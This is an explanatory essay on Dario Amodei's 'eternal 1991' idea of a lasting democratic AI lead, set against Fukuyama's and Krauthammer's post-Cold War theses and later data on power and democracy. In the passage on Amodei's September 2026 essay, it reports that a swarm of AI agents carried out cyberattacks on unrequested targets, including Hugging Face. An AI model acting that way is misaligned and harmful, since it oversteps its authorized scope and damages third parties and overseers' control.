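# The 1991 analogy in Dario Amodei's "eternal 1991": the end of history, the unipolar moment and a lasting lead in AI

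## What Amodei meant by an "eternal 1991"

An "eternal 1991" is a possible future in which democracies turn a lead in artificial intelligence into a lasting upper hand over autocracies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do. He described it as "a world where democracies have the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams are realized." Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued as the Cold War ended that liberal democracy (freely elected government limited by law and individual rights) had no serious ideological rival left.

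In January and February 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and the ground war lasted about a hundred hours. In August hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming president, and failed within three days. Gorbachev resigned on December 25, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist the next day. The year became shorthand for Western victory because the United States had shown that no other country could match its army, and the only other superpower had dissolved, along with the best-known alternative to liberal democracy.

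### The entente strategy

Amodei's argument concerns what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform top human experts in most fields and can run in millions of copies. His image for it is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." Most of the essay is hopeful about such systems, and Amodei expects them to improve human health almost by their nature. On politics he expects no such help. AI can serve both sides of a conflict, he reasons, and better propaganda and surveillance may suit autocrats especially well. So if AI is to favor democracy, somebody has to tilt it that way. His "current guess" at how to do so is an "entente strategy," which leads to the eternal 1991 in five steps:

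1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one." It secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It also offers a carrot: a share in the benefits of AI for countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad.
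3. More and more countries accept. The remaining rivals grow isolated, until they too are better off taking the bargain: they give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior opponent.
4. The democracies may then be able to turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage." This is the point at which Amodei speaks of an eternal 1991.
5. Democracy gains ground inside countries as well, because democratic governments can use better AI to counter autocracies' propaganda and to provide channels of information that autocracies cannot block.

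Amodei gives two main reasons for expecting democracy to spread within countries. Healthier and better-educated people tend to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders, and AI should make more people healthy and educated. Repressive governments also depend on keeping citizens from discovering how many others share their discontent. Amodei imagines every dissident carrying an uncensorable AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

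"Entente" is a diplomatic word for an understanding between states, familiar from the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei borrowed the term for AI. He says in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organization with a long record in defense, and that the paper lays out roughly the strategy he describes. The physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the name to Amodei and RAND in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He reports that others privately call the same plan "hegemony" or "crush China," and he thinks it is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

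Amodei hedges the argument heavily. He writes that the strategy "could optimistically" lead to an eternal 1991, but that it will be "very difficult to achieve" and will require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, as well as unusually wise judgments about when to use the carrot and when the stick. He describes even the general triumph of liberal democracy as "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely."

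He also knows that the first 1991 did not last. A few paragraphs before the phrase, Amodei recalls Fukuyama's forecast of a final triumph for liberal democracy and remarks that it "hasn't happened yet." He adds that trade with China failed to liberalize the country, as American policymakers had hoped, and that the world seems headed for a second Cold War. The word "eternal" is therefore important, because Amodei is proposing to repeat the victory of 1991 and make it last this time.

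In the October essay, the advantage lasts mostly for a political reason, which is that rivals come to prefer the bargain and stop competing. Whether they do depends on what they expect. A government convinced that the democracies will stay ahead has good reason to settle, but one that expects to catch up in a few years has good reason to wait and build its own chips in the meantime. Amodei's first step allows for a lead that everyone knows is temporary, which is a weak basis for such a bargain.

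### Unipolar or bipolar

Three months later Amodei offered a second, more technical answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that came close to the best American ones in some respects and at lower cost. Many people took this as a sign that American export controls on chips had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He wrote that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, according to reports he cited. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide a trade in millions.

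The outcome then depended on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, the world would be "bipolar," with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei did not expect such a world to stay balanced. China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses, and it has a very large industrial base, so it might gain a commanding position even if the two countries were equal in AI. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar," at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI.

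Amodei wrote that it was "unclear" how long that would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, because AI systems can eventually help to make even smarter AI systems. Through this process, known as recursive self-improvement, the leader's AI would improve faster than anyone else could follow. Unlike the bargain in the October essay, this would not require the rival's consent. In a footnote to that earlier essay, Amodei had expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, since obstacles other than a shortage of intelligence would come to limit it.

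In both texts Amodei distinguishes power from welfare. He writes in a footnote to the DeepSeek post that the aim is to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone, including China, should have the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

### The two-year limit

In February 2025 Jordan Schneider pressed Amodei on the size of the lead in an interview for ChinaTalk, Schneider's newsletter and podcast. Amodei said the biggest gap he could imagine was "a couple of years." He said anything greater was not feasible and that the United States should aim for two years. Even that would require keeping foreign governments from stealing the most powerful models, which he called quite challenging.

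In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described two uses for a lead of up to two years, both more modest than "eternal" suggests. The first was safety. If two countries are neck and neck, neither can pause to address the dangers of its own systems without falling behind. A country two years ahead could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be in front. The second was diplomacy. Amodei said the world would eventually have to work out some kind of international governance for AI, in part because the lead would be two years at most. He hoped the United States would lead the negotiations from a position of strength. He did not aim simply to crush the adversary, and he doubted that would work anyway.

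Amodei thought the critical period would fall in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but regarded that as almost irrelevant because AI was moving so fast. This is hard to reconcile with an eternal 1991 if the phrase means permanent technical superiority, but it fits better if the phrase means a permanent settlement. On that reading, a short lead at the right moment might be enough to set terms that outlast it. This assumes the terms would survive once China had caught up, and Amodei did not explain in the interview why they would.

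### From lasting lead to borrowed time

In 2026 Amodei's emphasis moved toward danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable," and about to gain almost unimaginable power. One danger he warned of there, by his own later summary, was a high-tech tyranny that used AI to repress its people. If such a tyranny could become permanent, it would be the opposite of the hoped-for eternal 1991, and preventing it is a good part of the case for a democratic lead.

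Amodei proposed the coalition again in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called on democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, defend one another with AI and spread its economic benefits. He wanted the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow until "ideally, the entire world would eventually join." This is almost the same as the entente strategy, though this time he didn't use the words "entente" or "1991" or mention Fukuyama. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that also called for democracies to stay ahead.

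Two details in the June essay bear on how long the advantage might last. First, Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Three years is more than the largest gap he had thought possible in February 2025, so by his own earlier estimate the democracies should not count on that kind of superiority. Second, he wrote that if some regimes never join, the coalition will at least be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them. Containment was American policy toward the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so a world that still needs it looks more like the Cold War than like 1991.

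By September Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He meant these measures to leave the American lead intact.

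*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, reports that under Amodei's plan democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China may pass them, and Amodei holds that it could then dominate them militarily. A larger lead leaves more time for safety, which is why Amodei's essay also urged Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's government was unimpressed and saw the essay as a return to the Cold War, which is supposed to have ended in 1991.

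Amodei (2026) keeps the same balance in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls," and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

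Amodei still wants the democracies to lead, but for a different reason. In 2024 he saw a lead as the first step toward a durable advantage, while in the autumn of 2026 he wants it to provide time for work on safety. His position changed most on recursive self-improvement. In January 2025 he saw it as a process that might make a temporary lead permanent. In September 2026 he wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all," and the legislation he outlined in November includes speed limits to prevent its full form. If such limits hold, the countries that obey them will largely be unable to secure a lasting lead by technical means, and will have to rely on the bargain that rivals accept.

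### A claim about ideas and a claim about power

The phrase "eternal 1991" combines two claims that are easy to confuse because both seemed true in 1991. "Fukuyama's dreams" refers to the idea that people everywhere will come to want liberal democracy, and that no other form of government will seriously compete with it. "The upper hand" refers to power, with one side too strong for any other to challenge. The columnist Charles Krauthammer made this second claim about the United States as the Cold War ended, and called the period the "unipolar moment."

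Military dominance and the spread of democracy could each happen without the other. A coalition could have unmatched weapons while most governments, and many of its own voters, had lost interest in liberal democracy. Democracy could also spread in a world of several roughly equal great powers. Amodei links the two by making the spread of democratic ideas depend on the coalition's power. He does not expect AI to favor democracy by itself, so he relies on the coalition's superior AI to open channels for those ideas that autocracies cannot block. The channels stay open only while the autocracies remain behind in AI. If China caught up, it could close them again, however attractive the ideas were.

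## Two theses from the end of the Cold War: Fukuyama and Krauthammer

Both claims that Amodei joined in "eternal 1991" predate 1991. Fukuyama's *The End of History?* appeared in *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy journal, in the summer of 1989, when the Berlin Wall was still standing and Fukuyama was deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff. Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment* began as a lecture in September 1990, weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and appeared in the winter 1990/91 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. The Soviet Union was in retreat but still existed, so both men were interpreting a trend without knowing its outcome.

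### A contest of ideas

Fukuyama used "history" to mean the long argument over how people should be governed. He took this meaning from the German philosopher Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught in Paris in the 1930s. Hegel held that ideas shape the material world in the long run, and that the contest of ideas ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena and the principles of the French Revolution triumphed. Kojève agreed that nobody could improve on the principles of liberty and equality, though much work remained after 1806, such as abolishing slavery and giving the vote to workers and women. He believed that even the two world wars only spread these principles further.

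This is a bold premise, and Fukuyama admitted that he had neither the space nor the ability to defend Hegel's philosophy in depth. His best evidence was timing. The faults of socialist economies had been obvious for thirty or forty years, but China and the Soviet Union turned away from central planning only in the 1980s. He argued that they did so because their leaders had changed their minds, not because material conditions had forced them to. But he conceded in a footnote that Soviet reform owed much to Moscow's fear of falling behind in military technology, which suggests that power played some part in the idea's victory.

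Fukuyama's second premise was that liberalism had defeated its two main challengers of the twentieth century. He thought fascism lost its appeal less because people found it revolting than because the endless conflict it promised led to ruin. Communism was the more serious challenger. Marx had said that liberal society could never resolve the conflict between capital and labor, and Fukuyama replied that the West had largely resolved it. Meanwhile, China had been breaking up its collective farms since 1978, and the economists around Gorbachev were calling for free markets.

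Fukuyama's standard was only that the two countries stop claiming to represent a higher form of society. He did not say that either was liberal or would be soon. By that standard, he thought China had already ceased to be a beacon for opponents of liberalism elsewhere, whatever became of its reforms.

Fukuyama then considered whether religion or nationalism could still rival liberal democracy. Islam offered a complete political alternative, but he saw little appeal in it for non-Muslims. Most nationalist movements wanted independence but had no program for organizing society afterward, so they were compatible with liberal democracy or almost any other system. A true rival would need to appeal, at least in principle, to people everywhere. He saw none, though he allowed that a new one might suddenly appear. He concluded that the world might be witnessing the arrival of liberal democracy as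 "the final form of human government."

Fukuyama's article predicted plenty of future events, including terrorism, wars of national liberation and perhaps a rise in ethnic violence. He expected the world to divide into a "post-historical" part, preoccupied with economics, and a "historical" part where the old struggles went on. He also made a forecast that events could count against. He thought large-scale war was becoming less likely, because it required large states still caught up in history, and there seemed to be fewer of those. Many readers nevertheless took him to mean that nothing important would happen again, and they cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, the massacre around Tiananmen Square and the invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing.

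The central thesis is much harder to refute. In his later book, Fukuyama wrote that the liberal idea was winning, more than liberal practice. Peru or the Philippines might fall back into dictatorship, but the new strongman would still claim to speak for the people, because no other source of legitimacy had worldwide appeal. A coup is therefore weak evidence for or against the thesis. Stronger evidence against it would be a large state that rejected liberal democracy, prospered, and persuaded people in other countries to want its system. The state's success would be especially important because Fukuyama's account of fascism implies that failure can kill an ideology, so success might also revive one.

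### What drives history

The article described a victory, and Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) tried to explain it. The book proposes that modern science and the desire for recognition drive history.

Fukuyama argued that science changes societies partly through war. A state that wants to stay independent has to match its enemies' weapons, which requires taxes, a central government, schools and people who can handle the technology. After an American fleet forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the country's new leaders replaced the samurai with a conscript army and made education compulsory. Prussia reformed after its defeat at Jena. Fukuyama put Gorbachev's first reforms in the same category, because Soviet leaders feared that they could not keep up with American missile defense and microelectronics.

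The same pressure tends to wear down a military lead. Fukuyama wrote that science let Europeans with rifles conquer people with spears, and that the spread of that science later helped the conquered regain some of their sovereignty.

Science also shapes societies through economic growth. Each new technology lets people produce more, but only if they organize their work efficiently. Workers move to cities, jobs become more specialized, and employers hire people for their training instead of their family ties. Societies that do this grow richer and come to resemble one another. Fukuyama believed an advanced economy would also have to be capitalist, because central planners could build steel mills but could not manage an economy that depended on information and constant innovation.

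But none of this requires democracy. In Fukuyama's image, science leads people to the gates of the Promised Land but not through them. The United States became a democracy before it industrialized, while Germany under Bismarck and Japan after 1868 industrialized under authoritarian rule. He thought that an authoritarian country with a market economy might grow faster than a democracy, since its government could ignore voters who wanted subsidies and welfare. He cited figures for 1961 to 1968, when a group of developing democracies grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year and a group of conservative authoritarian states by 5.2 percent. Evidence from a handful of countries over a few years hardly proves that dictatorship is better for growth, but it is enough to show that growth does not depend on democracy.

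Fukuyama tested three arguments that economic development leads to democracy anyway:

- **Complex societies need democracy to settle their conflicts.** He thought this worked for disputes over money between groups that already agreed on the rules, but much less well for disputes over nationality or inherited status.
- **Dictatorships decay, and their quarreling elites accept democracy as a compromise.** In that case democracy is nobody's first choice, and it may last only until one side is strong enough to do without it.
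- **Industry creates an educated middle class that demands a say.** Fukuyama found this the most powerful of the three, but he pointed out that students absorb whatever ideas are fashionable. In earlier decades many had come home from Western universities as communists or fascists.

Amodei's hope that AI will help democracy by making people healthier and better educated is close to the third argument and faces the same objection. Fukuyama concluded that science led "equally well" to an authoritarian or a liberal future, so if democracy was spreading, something else had to be pushing people toward it.

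### Recognition and the last man

Fukuyama thought the missing cause was the desire for recognition, the wish to have other people acknowledge one's worth. Plato called the part of the soul that feels this wish *thymos*, or spiritedness. It makes people angry when others treat them as worth less than they are, and ashamed when they fall short of their own standards.

Hegel built a theory of history on the desire for recognition. In his story, two men risk their lives in a fight for prestige alone, until one gives in to his fear and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he does not respect. Aristocratic societies never solved this problem, but the American and French revolutions did, by making people citizens who recognize one another as equals and whose dignity the state acknowledges by granting them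 rights.

According to Fukuyama, this explains why prosperity was not enough for people in Spain, South Korea or Brazil under authoritarian rule. As they became richer and better educated, they wanted governments that treated them as adults. It also explains why they might want democracy even if it made them no richer.

Fukuyama acknowledged that people also seek recognition for their nation or their god, and that those demands can tear a democracy apart. He called them less rational, because they depend on arbitrary distinctions between groups, and he expected nationalism to soften in time as religion had in Europe. But less rational demands can still be very strong. The desire for recognition explains why people rebel against humiliation better than it explains why they should settle on liberal democracy afterward.

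Another problem is that equal rights do not satisfy people who want others to recognize them as superior. Nietzsche had despised the typical citizen of a democracy as a "last man," comfortable, cautious and without great ambition. Fukuyama took the complaint seriously. He had already ended the 1989 article by predicting that the end of history would be "a very sad time," with technical problems and consumer demands in place of courage and idealism. He suggested that centuries of boredom might restart history.

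The book develops this into a warning that people who have no injustice left to fight may fight against justice itself, because they want a struggle. Democracies give ambitious people outlets such as business, politics and mountaineering, and Fukuyama's examples included Donald Trump, then a property developer. But he doubted that these outlets would satisfy everyone. He saw some of this desire for struggle in the French students who revolted in 1968, and a much more dangerous form in the crowds that cheered for war in August 1914, after a century without a general European war. People who sought such a struggle again would have nuclear weapons.

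Fukuyama thought that the memory of such wars and the attractions of modern economic life would hold most people back. Still, he wrote that no system could satisfy everyone everywhere, and that the dissatisfied could always restart history. He is still interested in the subject. His latest book is called *In the Realm of the Last Man*, and in a recent interview, Mounk's *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, he and Mounk discuss why recognition drives history more than material interest does.

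### The only first-rate power

As the Soviet Union was giving up the Cold War, Krauthammer argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter, anywhere in the world. Most people expected power to spread to several centers, especially Japan and Germany, whose economies were booming, but he thought they were confusing wealth with power. Germany and Japan had money, Britain and France had diplomatic weight and some military reach, and the Soviet Union had several kinds of power but was losing them all quickly.

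Krauthammer's evidence was the Persian Gulf crisis. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, he thought American troops moved in fast enough to stop Iraq from taking control of the whole Arabian Peninsula. Germany and Japan kept a low profile, and the European countries could not agree on a response. The United Nations passed resolutions and many countries sent forces, but Krauthammer called this "pseudo-multilateralism," meaning that one country acted essentially alone and recruited others for appearances. He argued that without American pressure, the world would have accepted the loss of Kuwait.

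The crisis was good evidence that nobody else could organize such a response. It was weaker evidence of what the United States could do against a major power, because Iraq was only a regional power and the Soviet Union supported the American position. American officials also had to travel the world asking allies to help pay for the deployment, and Krauthammer himself raised the question of whether the United States could still afford its role.

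Krauthammer did not think that America's commitments abroad would cause its decline. The United States was spending 5.4 percent of its national product on defense, compared with almost twice that share under President Kennedy, and it planned to cut the figure to 4 percent by 1995. Its share of the world economy was about what it had been for most of the century. If the country declined, he expected the causes to be domestic, such as low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity, growing welfare spending and a public that wanted a higher standard of living without paying for it. He also feared that Americans would tire of their role abroad and turn to isolationism.

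Krauthammer expected American dominance to end. Multipolarity, a world of several equal great powers, "will come in time," he wrote, perhaps in another generation or so. He thought the unipolar moment might last three or four decades, or only one if the United States ruined its economy. Counting from 1990, that puts its end between 2020 and 2030, or around 2000 if the economy failed.

Krauthammer did not expect the unipolar moment to be peaceful. He thought small, hostile states would soon be able to threaten the whole world, because they could buy missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons without having much industry of their own. He called them "Weapon States," and his main example was Iraq, followed by North Korea and perhaps Libya. His remedy was to deny them advanced technology, disarm those that got it anyway, and build defenses against missiles. He modeled the denial of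 technology on COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had restricted sales of technology to the communist bloc. This part of his remedy closely resembles Amodei's export controls.

### From a moment to an era

Twelve years later Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002) raised the estimate. Thirty or forty years had seemed bold in 1990, he wrote, but now seemed "rather modest," and the unipolar moment had become the unipolar era. Japan's economy had declined, Germany's had stagnated, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The United States spent more on its military than the next twenty countries combined. Krauthammer thought China would need decades to mount a challenge, even if it kept growing.

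Krauthammer was most impressed that other states had not balanced against the United States after 1990. In the past, states had usually balanced against a dominant power, as they did against Napoleon and twice against Germany. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Russia, India and Pakistan all moved closer to Washington. He also admitted that he had been wrong to predict isolationism, which never took hold.

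He repeated his warning about small states with terrible weapons, which he thought posed the only realistic threat to American dominance, or even to America as a functioning modern society. But he now thought the main challenge to unipolarity came "from the inside." Isolationists might give up the country's dominance by withdrawing from the world, and liberal internationalists might give it up by handing it over to treaties and international bodies. He wanted the United States to keep its dominance and to act without the approval of others when it had to.

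In 1990 Krauthammer thought other powers would eventually equal the United States whatever Americans did, but in 2002 he told them that "the choice is ours." He said it would be foolish to project from ten years' experience, but he was confident enough to write that the unipolar era could have a long future. The 2002 essay appeared shortly before the American invasion of Iraq, which he supported.

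### Telling the theses apart

Krauthammer agreed with Fukuyama about a good deal, including that communism was finished, and he later praised Fukuyama's book on its jacket as "scandalously brilliant." But they disagreed about what the end of communism would change. In the 1989 article Fukuyama criticized Krauthammer by name for expecting a Soviet Union without Marxism to behave like imperial Russia. He rejected the approach of predicting conflict from the number of great powers, and asked whether France and West Germany would really start arming against each other again if Russia and China disappeared.

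In a world of five equally strong democracies and no serious opponent of democracy, Fukuyama would consider history over, and Krauthammer would consider the unipolar moment over. Fukuyama himself imagined a small version of this, a democratic Europe with several powers, in which Germany had the strongest economy and its neighbors felt little military threat. Krauthammer would have worried, because he regarded a world of several great powers as unstable, citing the collapse of Europe's alliances into war in 1914.

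Now suppose one democracy is far stronger than everyone else, but millions of people in many countries believe in a different system and want to live under it. The world would be unipolar, but history would not have ended. By 2004, Krauthammer thought he was living in something like this world. His lecture that year, *Democratic Realism*, set out a foreign policy "for a unipolar world" and named a "new existential enemy," Arab-Islamic totalitarianism. The example is imperfect because Fukuyama had argued that political Islam had little appeal outside Muslim societies and so was not a universal rival.

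Amodei's word "eternal" therefore goes beyond both theses. Fukuyama claimed a kind of permanence for an ideal, liberal democracy, which could remain the best form of government even if the democracies became weaker than their rivals. He was not sure that people would stay content with it. Krauthammer was writing about power, and he expected it to pass. Combining the two theses does not produce a lasting upper hand either, because the spread of an idea does not stop other countries from growing stronger, and both men described how military technology reaches countries that did not invent it.

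## Why the advantage of the 1990s did not last

The American economy was about fifteen times the size of China's in 1991 and is about one and a half times its size in 2026. Liberal democracy kept spreading until about 2005 and has declined since. A country can lose its lead without making any mistakes, simply because others grow. It is harder to explain why people who already had liberal democracy began to lose interest in it.

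### A rival rose

| | 1991 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world output | about 26% | about 26% (2026) |
| China's share of world output | under 2% | about 17% (2026) |
| Japan's share of world output | about 15% | under 4% (2026) |
| US military spending as a multiple of China's | more than 20 | 2.8 (2025) |

The output shares use market exchange rates and come from World Bank data for 1991 and International Monetary Fund projections for 2026, which Kovalenko reports in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. The American share has hardly changed in 35 years, and much of the share China gained came from other rich countries, above all Japan. This matters for any strategy that depends on a coalition, because America's allies now account for a smaller share of the world economy.

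GDP at market exchange rates measures what a country can buy abroad, but Chinese soldiers, engineers and shipyard workers cost less than American ones. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, by about $11.7 trillion according to Statistics Times (2026).

The military gap is wider, though it too has narrowed. SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total, and China's at an estimated $336 billion, or 12 percent. It has no world total for 1991 because it lacks Soviet figures for that year. American spending was 3.2 times China's in 2024 and 2.8 times in 2025. Part of that drop is probably temporary. Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes a SIPRI researcher who expects the decline in American spending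 to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

China has done this without straining. Its military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, but in 2025 it was only 1.7 percent of national output, the same as the average since 2016. The United States spent 3.1 percent. At the American rate, China's military budget would be more than $600 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the American one. So far China has mostly relied on economic growth to fund its military, and it has room to spend a larger share of its output.

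### Whether unipolarity has ended

Scholars began to argue about how long American dominance would last almost as soon as it started. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne predicted that it would give way to a world of several great powers by about 2010. He argued that some states would grow faster than the United States and become able to challenge it, and that they would want to because no state can be sure how a much stronger one will behave. He expected them to balance against the United States by arming or forming alliances, and to copy its most successful methods. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, agreed. In 2000, with no alliance against the United States in sight, he still expected a new balance to form, but said that no one could use theory to predict when.

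In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that the United States was too far ahead for other states to balance against it. It led in every kind of power, and two oceans separated it from its potential rivals, which were neighbors in Europe and Asia. A rival that armed heavily would frighten its neighbors long before it could threaten the United States. Several rivals could form an alliance, but allies coordinate badly and rarely fight as well as a single state with the same resources. Wohlforth thought the main danger to American dominance was that the United States might not stay involved abroad.

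Others took positions in between. *Primacy and the Unipolar Moment*, a survey of the debate in an Australian army journal, describes Samuel Huntington's view that the unipolar moment had been brief and was over by 1999. He called the world "uni-multipolar" because the one superpower needed the help of regional powers to settle major problems, and he expected real multipolarity to follow sometime in the twenty-first century. At about the same time, Coral Bell thought that American dominance would last at least four more decades, and that a world of two superpowers was more likely to follow than a world of many.

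No balancing coalition had formed by Layne's date. He and Waltz had also expected Germany and Japan to become great powers, but Japan's economy stagnated, and Germany's military spending did not exceed 2 percent of its output again until 2025. They were right that uneven growth would produce a challenger. Wohlforth's point about geography has held up well, since China's neighbors are now arming against China. SIPRI reports that Japan's military spending rose by 61 percent between 2016 and 2025, and that Taiwan's increase in 2025 was its largest since at least 1988.

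Wohlforth still thinks the United States has no equal. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) concede that the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s is gone but say that "partial unipolarity" remains. They identified 13 kinds of military system, including nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and heavy transport planes, that let the United States control the open sea, the air and space. In eight of the 13, China had less than a fifth of the American level. It had more than a third in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. American firms earned 53 percent of worldwide profits in high-tech industries, and Chinese firms earned 6 percent.

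They attribute the slow pace of catching up to the difficulty of copying modern weapons. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build a fleet that could compete technically with Britain's, whereas a quiet nuclear submarine takes decades of experience to build. They had already argued in *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) that economic growth no longer turns into military power as directly as it once did.

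Joshua Shifrinson replied in *The End of the American Era*, part of the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), that the United States is still the strongest country but the world is no longer unipolar. The exchange includes the argument that a challenger does not need the best technology, only enough that is "good enough." China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips. In a war between the United States and China, the American lead in technology might not decide the outcome.

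The two sides agree on most of the facts. Brooks and Wohlforth measure power by resources, and by that standard the United States is well ahead globally. But they accept that China has created a fiercely contested zone near its own shores, where a war over Taiwan would be fought. The local balance may matter more than the global one for the kind of upper hand Amodei wants, which would persuade rivals to stop competing, because China did not have to match the United States everywhere to stop feeling that it must accept American terms.

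### Two decades of democratic decline

Democracy continued to spread for more than a decade after 1991. The New Republic article *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* counts about 35 electoral democracies in 1974, 69 in 1989 and around 110 in recent years, though the number has fallen since the mid-2000s. Freedom House, an American organization, scores political rights and civil liberties around the world each year. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* records a decline in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35.

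The losses look much larger when one counts people. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), by two of the survey's authors, reports that 21 percent of the world's population lives in a Free country, compared with 46 percent in 2005. Most of that drop is due to India, which Freedom House downgraded to Partly Free in 2021. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from an institute at the University of Gothenburg, also weights countries by population and finds that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but finds that 74 percent of people live in the autocracies. Whether the world is less democratic than in 1991 therefore depends largely on whether one counts countries or people.

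For most of the period, established democracies held up well. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout. The heaviest losses were among half-democratic countries, which optimists had expected to become full democracies. Nineteen of them became Not Free, and only nine became Free and remain so.

That pattern has begun to change. Six of the ten countries that V-Dem newly identifies as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America, including Italy, Britain and the United States. Freedom House's score for the United States has fallen 12 points on a 100-point scale since 2005, under presidents of both parties. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not class the country as a liberal democracy. This complicates the entente strategy, which relies on an American-led coalition to promote democracy elsewhere.

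These scores measure how countries are governed, which is only indirect evidence of what their people want. Surveys and elections in old democracies are better evidence. Mounk (2020), in *The End of History Revisited*, reports that younger citizens were less likely than older ones to call living in a democracy very important, and that people of all ages had become more open to authoritarian alternatives. Populist parties won about 8 percent of the vote across Europe in 2000 and 26 percent by the end of 2018.

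### Mistakes and resentments

American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal. During the debate over trade with China in 2000, President Clinton compared Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. China joined the World Trade Organization the next year, grew much richer and controlled the internet anyway. Freedom House now gives it 9 points out of 100 for freedom. Fukuyama had warned in 1992 that growth might not bring democracy. The policy hurt the West because it helped a rival grow, and because that rival's success suggested that a country could become rich and powerful without free elections. But China's economy had been expanding quickly since 1978, so access to Western markets explains only part of its rise.

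The invasion of Iraq in 2003 did more to discredit the promotion of democracy than to create a coalition against the United States. The United States went to war over weapons that turned out not to exist, then presented the occupation as a way to bring democracy to the Middle East. *The New Republic* observes that Iraq's Shiite majority wanted elections chiefly as a means to majority rule. France and Germany opposed the invasion, and some scholars saw their resistance as "soft balancing," the use of diplomacy, law and international institutions to restrain a stronger state. *Primacy and the Unipolar Moment* judges that such efforts had little success.

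The 2008 financial crisis began in the American mortgage market and spread to most rich democracies, while China's economy kept growing. The crisis weakened the belief that democracies were better at running an economy. But the decline in global freedom that Freedom House records started in 2006, so the crisis did not cause it, though it may have deepened it.

Russia's case is the most disputed. Its economy collapsed in the 1990s, and many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty and humiliation. NATO admitted former Soviet allies in 1999 and 2004, and in 2008 it promised that Ukraine and Georgia would eventually join. Critics of expansion see a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other feel threatened and respond in kind. Defenders reply that the new members asked to join because they feared Russia, and that Vladimir Putin's denial that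 Ukraine is a real nation has little to do with NATO. The invasion of 2022 does not prove either side right, but it suggests that Krauthammer had a better idea than Fukuyama of how Russia would behave after communism.

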